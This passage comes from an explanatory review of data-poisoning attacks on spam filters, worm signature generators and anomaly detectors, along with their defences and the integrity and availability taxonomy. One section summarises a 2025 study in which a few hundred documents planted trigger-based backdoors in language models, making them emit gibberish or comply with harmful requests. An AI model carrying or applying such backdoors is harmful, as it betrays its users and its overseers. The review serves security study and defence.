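| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 | 179 | 196 | 15.2% |

The exponential protection that Nelson and Joseph found is almost useless here. It becomes strong only when the attacker has to move the centre by a radius or more, and every exploit lay within a fifth of a radius of the boundary. Even for the most distant exploit, keeping all past data would have forced the attacker to send only 17 extra points.

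The limit on the attacker's share matters much more. An attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to hide the 20 exploits. The text of the longer version gives a range of 5% to 20%, but its results do not go above 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov checked the prediction of 15.2% for the WebDAV exploit by simulating an attack on a fixed-weight detector. The attack succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

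They also measured how many false positives these attacks caused and chose 0.5% as a reasonable cap. They estimated the rate from 500 requests, of which 0.5% is 2.5, so an operator would need a larger sample to enforce the cap reliably.

The attacker also has to turn each chosen point into a request that a server will accept. Kloft and Laskov proposed joining pieces of existing requests in the right proportions and hiding them in the body of a request type that does not need one, since servers should ignore that body. The resulting requests can be very long, which might draw attention. The problem is harder if the detector first applies a nonlinear transformation to its data. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, noted that the earlier method could construct attack points for such detectors only in the transformed space, with no practical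 way to turn them into real input.

### Letting small models vote on the training data

Defenders can also try to remove attacks from the training data before the detector learns from it. *Casting out Demons* (Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, 2008) proposed a method that works with many kinds of anomaly detector. It relies on any particular attack appearing only for short periods. For example, a worm outbreak fades as people repair or disconnect infected machines.

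The method has four steps:

1. Divide a long recording of traffic into slices of a few hours.
2. Train a separate small detector, or micro-model, on each slice.
3. Let every micro-model judge each packet in a second set of training data. A micro-model trained on an attack may accept that attack, but the others should call it abnormal.
4. If the share of votes calling a packet abnormal exceeds a threshold V, remove the packet. Train the final detector on the packets that remain.

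The micro-models' votes can count equally or in proportion to the number of packets each was trained on. The removed packets go into a second model, which describes abnormal traffic.

Cretu and colleagues tried this on 500 hours of traffic to three web and mailing-list servers. They used 300 hours to train 100 micro-models, 100 to train the final detector and 100 to test it. The recorded traffic already contained real attacks on forum software. They tested two detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both examine short byte strings in packets. Payl stores a centroid for each packet length, so it is similar to the detectors that Kloft and Laskov analysed.

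| Detector and server | Attacks caught, before → after cleaning | False positives, before → after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% → 100% | 0.07% → 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% → 100% | 0.01% → 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% → 100% | 0.04% → 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% → 77% | 0.84% → 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% → 61% | 6.02% → 10.43% |
| Payl, lists | 64% → 87% | 64.14% → 2.40% |

Before cleaning, Anagram had learned the attacks as normal traffic and missed every one. Averaged over all six rows, the detection rate rose from 17% to 87%, which matches the fivefold increase Cretu and colleagues reported. These are best-case figures because the team chose V to maximise detection. They argued that operators could find good settings automatically. Most of the team later studied how to automate a detector's upkeep in *Adaptive anomaly detection via self-calibration and dynamic updating*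 (2009).

Even a low false positive rate produces many alarms on a busy server. At 0.34%, Anagram would have raised about 2,200 false alarms in the 656,000 test packets sent to www, 70 of which were attacks. Cretu and colleagues therefore proposed sending suspicious packets to a "shadow" copy of the server, which runs slowly but checks whether a packet carries out an attack. A false positive would then only delay a legitimate request. They estimated that with a shadow server 44 times slower than the real one, cleaned Anagram would add 4% to the average response time on www1, while cleaned Payl would nearly quadruple it.

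### The patient attacker

An attacker can defeat the vote by making the attack appear in most of the slices. Cretu and colleagues tested this by adding mirela, one of the forum attacks, to the data for every micro-model and to the second training set. Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to 29% on www1, 38% on www and 36% on lists. The false positive rate did not rise on any of them, so an operator would have had no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

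This attack takes time but very little traffic. The threshold was 0.35, so with equal votes an attack packet would survive if 65 of the 100 micro-models accepted it. If one packet is enough to mislead a micro-model, the attacker could send one every three hours for about eight days, then make sure the attack also appears in the second training set. On www1, that is roughly one packet in 23,000. Like the boiling frog attack, it requires persistence, but the attacker does not have to increase the amount of attack traffic over time.

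The attacker has to keep repeating similar bytes. In another test, Cretu and colleagues used the program CLET to make 2,100 varied copies of a piece of attack code. They put 20 into each micro-model's training data and 100 into the second training set. The vote among micro-models removed all 100, because about 82% of the byte strings in these copies had not appeared in the micro-models' training data. Varying the code this way, called polymorphism, helps a worm avoid signatures, but in this test it kept earlier copies from making later ones look normal.

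To deal with repeated attacks, Cretu and colleagues proposed that organisations share their models of abnormal traffic. An attack that has saturated one site's training data may be rare enough at another for the vote to remove it, so the second site's abnormal model can help the first. They tested two ways of using these models on Anagram, poisoning one server at a time with each of the four forum attacks in the recordings:

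- *Direct comparison* deletes from the poisoned model any byte string that also appears in another site's abnormal model. This took under 30 seconds and restored detection to 100%, but it also deleted some legitimate strings. False positives rose to between 0.24% and 0.71%.
- *Indirect comparison* checks the original training packets against the other sites' abnormal models and retrains without the matches. This took between 11 and 33 minutes. It also restored detection to 100%, with false positives of 0.10% to 0.26%.

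In these tests, the other two servers were never poisoned. An attacker could still succeed by sending the same packets to every participating site for long enough, but Cretu and colleagues thought this would take considerable resources and knowledge of which sites were taking part.

Sharing also means that a dishonest participant could influence another site's detector by adding that site's ordinary content to the abnormal model it shares. The other site would then delete that content from its own model and raise false alarms about it. Cretu and colleagues recognised this danger but left defences, such as reputation systems, for later work.

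## What the attackers needed, and whether it was realistic

All the attacks on signature generators, spam filters and anomaly detectors use data that an outsider can send. They differ in how much data they need and what the attacker has to know. The table compares the main attacks.

| Attack | What the attacker sends | Who labels it | Share of the training data | What the attacker must know | Feedback needed | Effect |
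|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake worm flows (Polygraph) | A harmless fake or two with each worm copy | A flow classifier, wrongly | 50–67% of the suspicious pool | Polygraph's method, some strings common in web requests | None | All three signature types failed in 20–85% of runs |
| Red herrings (Polygraph) | Real worm copies with spurious strings | A flow classifier, correctly | All the worm samples | Polygraph's method | None for random strings; for dropped strings, when a new signature is in use | About 30% of vulnerable machines infected instead of 0.5% |
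| Allergy attack (Autograph) | Scans, then pieces of legitimate requests | A scanning test, wrongly | The whole suspicious pool in the test | The text of the requests to block | None | The filter blocks those requests |
| Dictionary attack (SpamBayes) | Spam containing a word list | The user, correctly | 1% of messages | The victim's language | None | 36% of legitimate mail misclassified |
| Focused attack (SpamBayes) | Spam containing guessed words | The user, correctly | 1–2% of messages | About half of the target email's words | None | 32% of targets misclassified in the first test, over 90% in later ones |
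| Pseudospam (SpamBayes) | Harmless text under a spammer's header | The user or the filter, as legitimate | 1% of messages | The header of the later spam | None | Over 80% of the later spam misclassified |
| Chaff (principal components) | Junk traffic on one route | Nobody | 10% more traffic on the route's links for a week | Current traffic where the chaff enters | None | 28% of floods missed instead of 3.7% |
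| Boiling frog (principal components) | Slowly increasing junk traffic | Nobody | 5% growth a week for three weeks | Current traffic where the chaff enters | None | 50% of floods missed |
| Moving a centroid | Requests on the detector's boundary | Nobody | 5.5–15.2% of requests | Where the centre is at every step | Yes, or a view of all the traffic | The chosen exploit passes as normal |
| Repeated attack (micro-models) | The same attack packet every few hours | Nobody | Perhaps one packet in 23,000 | Roughly how the defender slices the data | None | Detection falls from 100% to 29–38% |

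### Differences that the percentages hide

Only the fake worm flows and the allergy attack depend on a classifier's mistake, and pseudospam depends on a user's neglect. Every label is correct in the dictionary, focused and red herring attacks. The anomaly detectors don't use labels.

Few of the attackers need feedback, so the common precaution of limiting feedback is less effective against them. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an account of how Google defends its services against abuse, advises operators to reveal as little as possible about a classifier's decisions and to delay what they do reveal. This slows down an attacker who tests variants of a message until one gets through, but it would not hinder someone who poisons a spam filter by emailing it a dictionary, because that attacker doesn't need to see the filter's decisions.

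The attacks also take different amounts of time. The fakes that mislead Polygraph are sent with the worm, so they need no preparation. The dictionary attack needs one burst of mail before the filter next retrains. The boiling frog attack takes weeks, and the attack on the micro-models takes about eight days, because both require the attacker to avoid standing out at any one moment. An attacker with a deadline, such as a contractor bidding for work, might not have that long.

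The percentages are shares of different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks by difficulty. The 67% in the Polygraph experiments is one of the largest in the table, but it meant only ten fake flows beside five worm copies, which made the attack one of the easiest. The 1% in the dictionary attack was about three-quarters of the training data when counted in tokens, and the attack emails would take up about 80 megabytes. The 10% in the backbone attack is a share of all the traffic on several major links for a week.

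### What defeats each type of defence

RONI and the vote among micro-models both screen new training data by checking it against other data. RONI fails when the attack harms messages the defender has no examples of, as the focused attack does. For the same reason, a corpus of old web requests cannot protect a page whose address contains tomorrow's date. The vote among micro-models fails when the attacker has also poisoned most of the data used to train them.

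ANTIDOTE uses a robust statistic, the median absolute deviation, to limit the effect of extreme values. An attacker can instead defeat it by sending moderate values often, though this took about three times as much chaff in the two-link example.

Better labelling through taint analysis stops attacks that need a wrong label, such as fake worm flows, but not red herrings, because these arrive in real worms, which are correctly labelled. Semantic analysis deals with both, but spam filters have no equivalent test, because no particular word makes a message spam.

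A defender can limit how much any one message, sender or signature changes the system, but an attacker can respond by splitting the attack into small pieces. With a limit of 1,000 tokens per message, the dictionary attack would need 9,000 emails. These would make up nearly half of the training messages instead of 1%, and an administrator would be much more likely to notice them. The limit would not affect the focused attack, whose emails can be as short as ordinary mail.

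Kloft and Laskov's guarantee for centroid detectors also bounds the attacker's influence, but it holds only while the attacker's share of the traffic stays low. An attacker with enough machines can raise that share.

### Objections to the attacks

An email containing 90,000 words is conspicuous. Nelson and colleagues expected defenders to pay more attention to the number of messages than to their length, but a program can easily check length. Being conspicuous is therefore a real problem for the dictionary attack as tested, but much less of one for the focused attack and for chaff traffic that grows by a few percent a week.

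A second problem is motive, since a spammer earns nothing directly when a filter blocks someone else's mail. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, wrote that putting random words or book excerpts into spam had proved "a glorious waste of time". He said spammers had turned instead to confusing the parser, the part of a filter that splits a message into words. He was writing about getting spam delivered, which was what spammers cared about, rather than getting other people's mail blocked.

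Other people do gain from false positives, however. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about using Google to take out a competitor, and describes a group on the forum 4chan that tried to lower the CNN app's ranking in 2017 with thousands of one-star reviews. These cases show that people will abuse a feedback system to hurt someone else, but they don't show that the abuse retrained a classifier.

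Polygraph and Autograph were research prototypes, and the researchers had to write the polymorphic worms themselves. Nobody had much reason to attack either system in earnest. But antivirus companies later automated the same task, turning suspicious samples into signatures, and in 2013 an attacker exploited Microsoft's automation.

Many of the results come from simulation or calculation. Newsome and colleagues calculated how far a worm with red herrings would spread, and Rubinstein and colleagues simulated the floods on the backbone. The tests on SpamBayes and Autograph ran the actual programs on real mail or recorded packets, so they show that an attacker can mislead these learners. They cannot show whether an administrator would notice in time or whether anyone would make the effort.

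### Evidence from working systems

The clearest report of spammers trying to poison a filter comes from Bursztein at Google, who wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

These spammers could report messages as users and so choose the labels themselves, which the attacker in the SpamBayes experiments could not do. As in the pseudospam attack, their aim was to get later spam delivered. The account shows that spammers attempt poisoning at scale, but Bursztein does not say whether any attempt worked or how much of the training data the spammers supplied.

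He recommends three defences:

- Limit how many training examples each user can contribute.
- Run the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic and compare their verdicts before launch.
- Keep a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must handle correctly.

The golden dataset resembles RONI, except that it tests each retraining as a whole instead of testing each message. It therefore needs far less computation, but when a test fails, the defender cannot tell which messages did the damage. It also shares RONI's weakness against focused attacks. Bursztein notes that per-user limits, which restrict accounts and network addresses, have fed a black market in both.

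The incident at Microsoft closely resembles an allergy attack. On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to identify a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation*, report that the error affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected it within eight hours. They traced the error to hundreds of crafted files that had reached Microsoft's automated systems the day before. The files were harmless but contained fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to detect malware.

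*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), a set of talk slides, explains the failure. The attacker inserted the fragments into clean programs and uploaded about 300 of the modified files to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Microsoft's system treated these files as disguised malware and built signatures from their clean code, so the signatures also matched the original programs. The system flagged a file because of one part of it and took the signature from another, a weakness Chung and Mok had described in 2006.

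Antivirus companies also shared samples and gave weight to one another's verdicts, so one company's mistake could make others more likely to repeat it. Microsoft later stopped its automated rules from counting other companies' detections. From late April the attacker sent about 2,000 more files, this time junk, apparently to look for weak signatures. Batchelder and Jia searched three months of records for signs that someone had used the method against a specific victim. They found six suspicious events but nothing conclusive, and did not identify the attacker.

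Rivalry between companies is one possible motive for such attacks. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, two former employees of the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky Lab accused it of tricking competitors' products, including Microsoft's, into flagging harmless files. The company strongly denied this, and Eugene Kaspersky said his firm had itself been a victim of such activity, according to Krebs on Security (2015), a news site about computer crime. The chief executive of a competitor, Dr.Web, told the site that both firms had experimented with ways to expose vendors who blindly accepted shared malware data. The accusation rests on anonymous sources, so it is weak evidence about who carried out such attacks.

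### What practitioners report

Surveys disagree widely about how common poisoning is. For *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, 24 of whom said that someone had circumvented one of their AI systems. When asked what happened, only five described attacks on the learning system, two of which were poisoning. Another nine answers were too vague to classify.

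In one of the two poisoning cases, employees of a partner company, hired to label training data, felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work. Like the Gmail spammers, they controlled the labels, which most of the early attackers could influence only indirectly.

Mitchell (2025), in *One in four UK & US firms hit by AI data poisoning attacks*, reports a far higher figure. In a survey of 3,001 security managers for the *IO State of Information Security Report*, 26% said their organisation had experienced AI data poisoning in the past year. The managers judged for themselves what counted as poisoning, and the 2022 answers suggest that many of these incidents would turn out to be something else if the managers had to describe them.

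In another survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) examined opportunities for attack rather than incidents. They asked 271 practitioners about outside access to their training data. Outsiders had no access in 71.6% of cases, and the data was public in 6.6%. But a tenth of the practitioners who kept their data closed took more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where it was still exposed.

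Grosse and colleagues also cite a review of 16 later poisoning papers, most of them on computer vision. The attacker altered 10–30% of the training data in 13 of these papers and even more in the other three. Few practitioners had systems that drew 10–30% of their training data from public sources. The SpamBayes attacks are more realistic than much of the later research because they need only 1–2% of the training messages and a spam filter has to accept mail from strangers.

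Recent overviews confirm that real-world poisoning is thinly documented. INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for security studies, lists four prominent real-world cases of data poisoning, but one of them is a research study on the drug warfarin. Vectra AI, a security company, reports in its guide *Data poisoning* that it found no figure for how often poisoning occurs in any source it checked, although the IO survey had published one. Attackers do try to poison working systems, but nobody has reliably measured how often they succeed.

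### Why 250 documents and 1% of messages measure different things

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) found that the success of an attack on a language model depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their percentage of the training data. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). In the main comparison, each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

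Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured the model's perplexity (roughly, how unpredictable its text is) with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

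The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model, that would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as the 250 documents contained.

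Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a later and smaller stage of training. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests when the request contained a trigger. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on whether they were mixed with 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones.

The study covered a few simple behaviours and did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage would survive later safety training. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

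The SpamBayes formula helps to explain why some attacks depend on the number of attack emails and others on their share of the training mail. If a word has never appeared in earlier mail, 50 attack emails containing it raise its spam score above 0.99 with the settings used earlier (x = 0.5 and s = 1). This is true whether the filter has trained on ten thousand messages or a million, because none of the legitimate messages contain the word.

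If a word appears in 1% of legitimate mail and in no spam, the attacker has to get it into 1% of the spam as well to make it neutral. The number of emails this takes grows in proportion to the spam the filter has trained on, from about 50 for 5,000 spam messages to about 5,000 for 500,000.

A trigger phrase is like the unused word in that ordinary text does not contain it. The comparison is loose, since a language model does not keep a separate score for each word. Training on more clean text might still have diluted the poison, but Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

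A percentage is therefore the better measure when the attacker has to outweigh other people's data, as in most of the dictionary attack or when legitimate traffic keeps pulling a detector's centre back, and a count is better when the poisoned data covers something that nobody else's does. The focused attack involves both, because the filter may never have seen the name of a rival's new product but will know most of the other words in the bid. The 2025 result does not mean that 250 emails could make a large provider's filter block ordinary mail.

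## How the attacks were sorted into integrity and availability, and what the words mean now

In March 2006, two months before Perdisci and colleagues published their attack on Polygraph, a group at Berkeley proposed a general way to classify attacks on learning systems. Researchers still use two of the group's terms, "integrity" and "availability", but now distinguish them differently, so some of the early attacks have changed category.

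### Three axes

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) presented the scheme in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* Their running example was a detector that sorts network events into normal ones and intrusions. They classified attacks on such a system along three axes:

- *Influence.* A causative attack changes what the system learns by influencing its training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and looks for mistakes the system already makes, for example by probing it.
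- *Security violation.* An integrity attack gets intrusions classified as normal, so it produces false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes effectively unusable.
- *Specificity.* A targeted attack concerns one input or a few. An indiscriminate attack has a looser goal, such as getting any intrusion at all past the detector. Most attacks fall somewhere between these extremes.

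Poisoning attacks are causative, and evasion is exploratory. The other two axes divide poisoning attacks into four types, according to what the attacker wants to achieve:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | Let one particular intrusion through | Cause enough errors to make the system unusable for one person or service |
| Indiscriminate | Let at least one intrusion through | Cause enough errors to make the learner unusable |

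An integrity attack can succeed with a single error, while an availability attack must cause enough errors that someone stops using the system.

Barreno and colleagues also suggested defences for each type, though they called this part of the paper speculative. For all four types of poisoning they proposed regularisation, which penalises complicated rules so that the learner follows its training data less closely. For targeted attacks they added randomisation, because an attacker has to do more work to move the learner's boundary past one particular input if the boundary is placed partly at random. They recommended the same defences against integrity attacks as against availability attacks.

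### What came before the scheme and what came out of it

The scheme came before nearly all the practical poisoning attacks. Barreno and colleagues reviewed Kearns and Li's theorem and several ways of evading spam filters, but no attack on a worm signature generator. The only poisoning attack they analysed in detail was their own, on a detector that learns the centre of normal traffic.

The worm researchers used different terms. Perdisci and colleagues wrote about "noise injection", Newsome and colleagues about "delusive" attackers and "red herrings", and Chung and Mok about "allergy attacks". Graham-Cumming's type I and type II attacks on spam filters, published in the same year, roughly matched the Berkeley group's integrity and availability attacks.

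The attacks on SpamBayes, by contrast, came from the taxonomy. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and his colleagues had already asked whether an attacker could cause a filter to reject valid email. In his 2008 dissertation, Barreno wrote that the group used the taxonomy to find types of attack that had received little attention. This led them to attacks that manipulate training data to deny service.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) gave a similar account in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. They noted that spammers mostly used exploratory integrity attacks, such as disguising suspicious words, and that other researchers had studied these in detail. They found causative attacks more compelling.

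Huang and colleagues chose availability for a practical reason. To get spam accepted by poisoning a filter, an attacker would normally need users to label spam as legitimate, and the group considered this unrealistic. They thought it easier to write a strange message that users would mark as spam even though it advertised nothing. The group had nevertheless tested one attack meant to get spam accepted, called pseudospam, in 2009.

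Huang and colleagues made an exception for web-based email, where some users may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose. Spammers later did this to Gmail by reporting large amounts of spam as "not spam".

The backbone anomaly detector used no labels, so this obstacle did not arise. Huang and colleagues thought integrity and availability attacks on it might both be feasible. The attack they describe is an integrity attack, because the attacker wants a later flood to go unnoticed.

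### What the 2010 paper added

The 2010 journal paper *The Security of Machine Learning* linked each type of violation to a security goal. Barreno and colleagues defined the integrity goal as keeping attackers away from the system's assets, and the availability goal as keeping them from interfering with normal operation. Integrity attacks compromise assets through false negatives, and availability attacks cause denial of service, "usually via false positives".

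This definition of availability is narrower than the one from 2006, which required errors of both kinds. Nelson and colleagues had already narrowed it further in 2008, when they defined an availability violation in the SpamBayes experiments simply as creating false positives, in which the filter blocks legitimate mail.

The 2010 paper also described an attack as a game between a defender and an attacker:

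1. The defender chooses a learning procedure H.
2. The attacker chooses one procedure for influencing the training data and another for influencing the data that the system will later judge. In an exploratory attack, the attacker has only the second.
3. The system trains on a dataset X and produces a classifier f = H(X).
4. The classifier judges a new dataset E. The defender's total cost is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all the items in E, where x is an item, f(x) is the system's verdict and y is the correct answer.

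The influence axis determines which moves the attacker can make, and the other two axes determine the cost function C. C assigns high costs to false negatives in an integrity attack and to false positives in an availability attack. A targeted attack concentrates the costs on a few items, while an indiscriminate attack spreads them over many.

For example, suppose a customer receives 1,000 legitimate emails, one of which is a contractor's bid. To represent a dictionary attack, we could set the cost at 1 for each legitimate email the filter blocks. To represent a focused attack on the bid, we could set it at 1,000 for blocking the bid and zero for everything else.

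| What the filter does | Cost in a dictionary attack | Cost in a focused attack |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks 360 ordinary emails and delivers the bid | 360 | 0 |
| Blocks only the bid | 1 | 1,000 |

The cost function can describe attacks that the labels cannot. For instance, it can give both types of error a high weight, or count one missed worm as equal to 500 blocked requests.

Barreno and colleagues had trouble finding examples of one combination, exploratory availability attacks on the learning part of a system. They suspected that an attacker who wants to deny service but cannot influence the training has easier options. In their spam example, the attacker buries the victim's real mail without any classifier having to make a mistake. The attacker sends a large spam campaign with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounced messages, out-of-office replies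 and angry complaints.

Another of their examples depends more closely on the learning system. Some spam filters analysed images for hidden advertisements, which took much longer than checking text. An attacker could send many emails with images to slow the filter and delay everyone's mail.

### Privacy and other additions in 2011

Huang and colleagues added a third type of violation, privacy, in which an attacker uses a system's responses to work out confidential information in its training data. For example, an attacker might send test messages to a company's spam filter to find out which project names appear in the company's private mail. The 2006 paper had mentioned that a learner's decision boundary might reveal something about its training data, but had not made this a category. The early poisoning attacks all aim to change the system's decisions, so none of them is a privacy violation.

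The 2011 paper also distinguished two ways of corrupting data. In the insertion model, the attacker can add a limited number of items but can put anything in them. In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the items, but only by a limited amount.

The attacks on SpamBayes follow the insertion model, because a spammer writes whole emails but cannot change anyone else's. The attack on the backbone detector follows the alteration model, because each item in its data measures traffic over a few minutes, and the attacker can only add to traffic that other people are also sending.

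### Where each attack belongs

The table classifies the early attacks under the scheme. The Berkeley group assigned some of the labels in the years shown, and the others follow from its definitions. The last column applies the US government's definitions from March 2025, discussed below.

| Attack | Violation in the Berkeley scheme | Specificity | Basis for the Berkeley label | Violation by the 2025 definitions |
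|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake worm flows (Polygraph) | Integrity | Targeted | Definitions | Integrity, though open to dispute |
| Red herrings (Polygraph) | Integrity | Either | Berkeley, 2010 | Integrity |
| Correlated outlier (Polygraph) | Availability | Either | Berkeley, 2010 | Depends on the defender's threshold |
| Planting a worm's strings in the innocuous pool | Integrity | Targeted | Definitions | Integrity |
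| Allergy attack (Autograph) | Availability | Either | Berkeley, 2010 | Integrity if it blocks one page, availability if it blocks a whole site |
| Dictionary attack (SpamBayes) | Availability | Indiscriminate | Berkeley, 2008 | Availability |
| Focused attack (SpamBayes) | Availability | Targeted | Berkeley, 2008 | Integrity |
| Pseudospam (SpamBayes) | Integrity | Targeted at spam with one type of header | Definitions | Integrity |
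| Chaff, sudden or gradual (principal components) | Integrity | Targeted | Berkeley, 2011 | Integrity |
| Moving a centroid | Integrity | Targeted | Berkeley, 2006 | Integrity |
| Repeated attack (micro-models) | Integrity | Targeted | Definitions | Integrity |

Barreno and colleagues put Kearns and Li's theorem under all four types of poisoning, because it limits what any learner can achieve whichever errors the attacker wants. They did not include Perdisci and colleagues' attack in their table of related work.

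### Three attacks that are hard to place

The correlated outlier attack leaves the choice of error to the defender, who must either block some legitimate requests or miss the worm.

The 2010 paper calls this an availability attack because it makes the filter block legitimate traffic. That happens if the defender sets the threshold low. Polygraph's own limit on false positives would raise the threshold and let the worms through, which would make it an integrity attack. The same worm copies can therefore cause either violation, depending on a setting the attacker does not control.

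Perdisci and colleagues' fake worm flows raise a similar problem. They leave the worm undetected by Polygraph's conjunction and token-subsequence signatures, which makes them an integrity attack in the Berkeley scheme. But when used against the Bayes signature, they leave the defender with the same choice as the correlated outlier attack.

"Integrity" seems the better label for the attack under both the old and new definitions, because the attacker mainly wants one particular worm to go unnoticed. Later writers have nevertheless cited the whole attack as an availability attack. This makes some sense if the service under attack is the signature generator, which no longer produces anything useful against that worm. But the generator may still work against other worms, and legitimate traffic still gets through if the defenders keep a strict limit on false positives.

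The focused attack counts as an availability attack only under the 2008 definition, in which any false positive is enough. Nelson and colleagues accordingly called it a "Causative Targeted Availability attack". Under the 2006 definition, a targeted availability attack must make the system unusable for one person or service, and a filter that hides one bid but handles everything else correctly is still usable.

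The labels also reveal little about the attacker's motive. A spammer could use a dictionary attack, which is an availability attack, to make users turn off the filter so that advertisements get read. Getting advertisements read is also the usual purpose of an integrity attack on a spam filter.

### Poisoning without a malicious class

The Berkeley scheme assumes that the system separates harmful inputs from harmless ones. Without that distinction, there are no false positives or false negatives in the security sense. When researchers began to poison classifiers that don't make this distinction, they needed another way to describe the damage.

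The 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* is an early example. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested their attack on images of handwritten digits, such as sevens and ones. Neither digit is an intrusion, so mistaking a seven for a one is simply an error.

Their attack adds a training example designed to do as much damage as possible:

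1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this example included, and measure its loss on a separate set of validation images.
3. Calculate which small change to the example would increase the loss fastest, and make that change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the loss stops increasing.

The attacker tries to maximise

L = the sum of max(0, 1 − y × f(x)) over the validation images

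where f(x) is the SVM's score for an image x, and y is +1 for one digit and −1 for the other. If sevens are +1 and ones are −1, a seven with a score of −0.5 adds 1.5 to the loss, and so does a one with a score of +0.5. The formula treats errors on the two digits alike, so the attacker is trying to make the classifier worse in general.

In the runs Biggio and colleagues illustrated, the SVM used 100 training images, and a single attack example raised its error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed the attacker knew the training data and could choose the label of the added example. They acknowledged that the second assumption may fail for a spam filter, because users supply the labels.

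Biggio and colleagues called their attack "causative" and a form of "poisoning", citing the Berkeley scheme for the first term. They did not call it an availability attack, so others must have added that label later. They wrote that earlier researchers had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors, although Nelson had helped poison SpamBayes four years before.

The newer meaning of "availability" is in one respect closer to the 2006 definition than to the 2008 one, because Barreno and colleagues originally counted errors of both kinds, as the loss formula does. But they also required the system to become effectively unusable, and an error rate of 15% to 20% would not do that to every classifier.

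The Berkeley researchers never settled on one definition. Huang and colleagues repeated the 2006 wording, which included errors of both kinds, but then explained an availability violation as the system filtering out harmless inputs as false positives. In their 2019 book, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues still described causative availability attacks as producing "unacceptably high false-positive rates".

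Researchers have also used "availability attack" for a way of protecting data from unauthorized use. *Toward Availability Attacks in 3D Point Clouds* applies the idea to sets of points that record the shape of objects. The data's owner makes changes too small to notice, so that any model trained on the data without permission has low accuracy. The owner corrupts the data to defend it, whereas Barreno and colleagues' scheme treated the person who corrupts the data as the attacker and the person who trains the model as the defender. The model's false positives also have no special importance in this use of the term.

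### The official definitions of 2025

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a guide to attacks on AI systems, partly to give researchers and companies a common terminology. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote the March 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which has the same title as the 2011 paper. For systems that classify or predict, NIST (2025) divides attacks into three groups by the attacker's goal:

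- An *availability breakdown* disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to the system's services.
- An *integrity violation* makes the system perform badly at its intended task and produce predictions that suit the attacker.
- A *privacy compromise* leaks restricted information about the system or its training data.

NIST lists the 2012 attack on support vector machines as availability poisoning, along with attacks on neural networks and linear regression. Linear regression predicts a number, such as a price, so it cannot produce false positives. "Availability" here clearly refers to general performance, not to whether harmless inputs are blocked.

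The guide also counts energy-latency attacks as availability attacks. For these, an attacker only needs to be able to query a system already in use. The image-heavy spam that Barreno and colleagues imagined in 2010 would have worked similarly, by using up the filter's processing time.

Under integrity, NIST lists evasion and three kinds of poisoning. *Targeted poisoning* changes the system's output for a few chosen inputs. *Backdoor poisoning* makes the system misclassify inputs that contain a pattern chosen by the attacker. *Model poisoning* changes the model itself and can also be used to attack availability. The gibberish backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested on language models would count as an integrity violation under this list, although it makes the model useless whenever the trigger appears.

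The table shows how the definitions changed:

| Year | Integrity attack | Availability attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Intrusions pass as normal | So many errors of both kinds that the system is effectively unusable |
| 2008 | False negatives | False positives |
| 2010 | Harm to assets through false negatives | Denial of service, usually through false positives |
| 2011 | Intrusions pass as normal | The 2006 definition, explained as false positives |
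| 2025 | Predictions that suit the attacker | Loss of timely and reliable access to the system |

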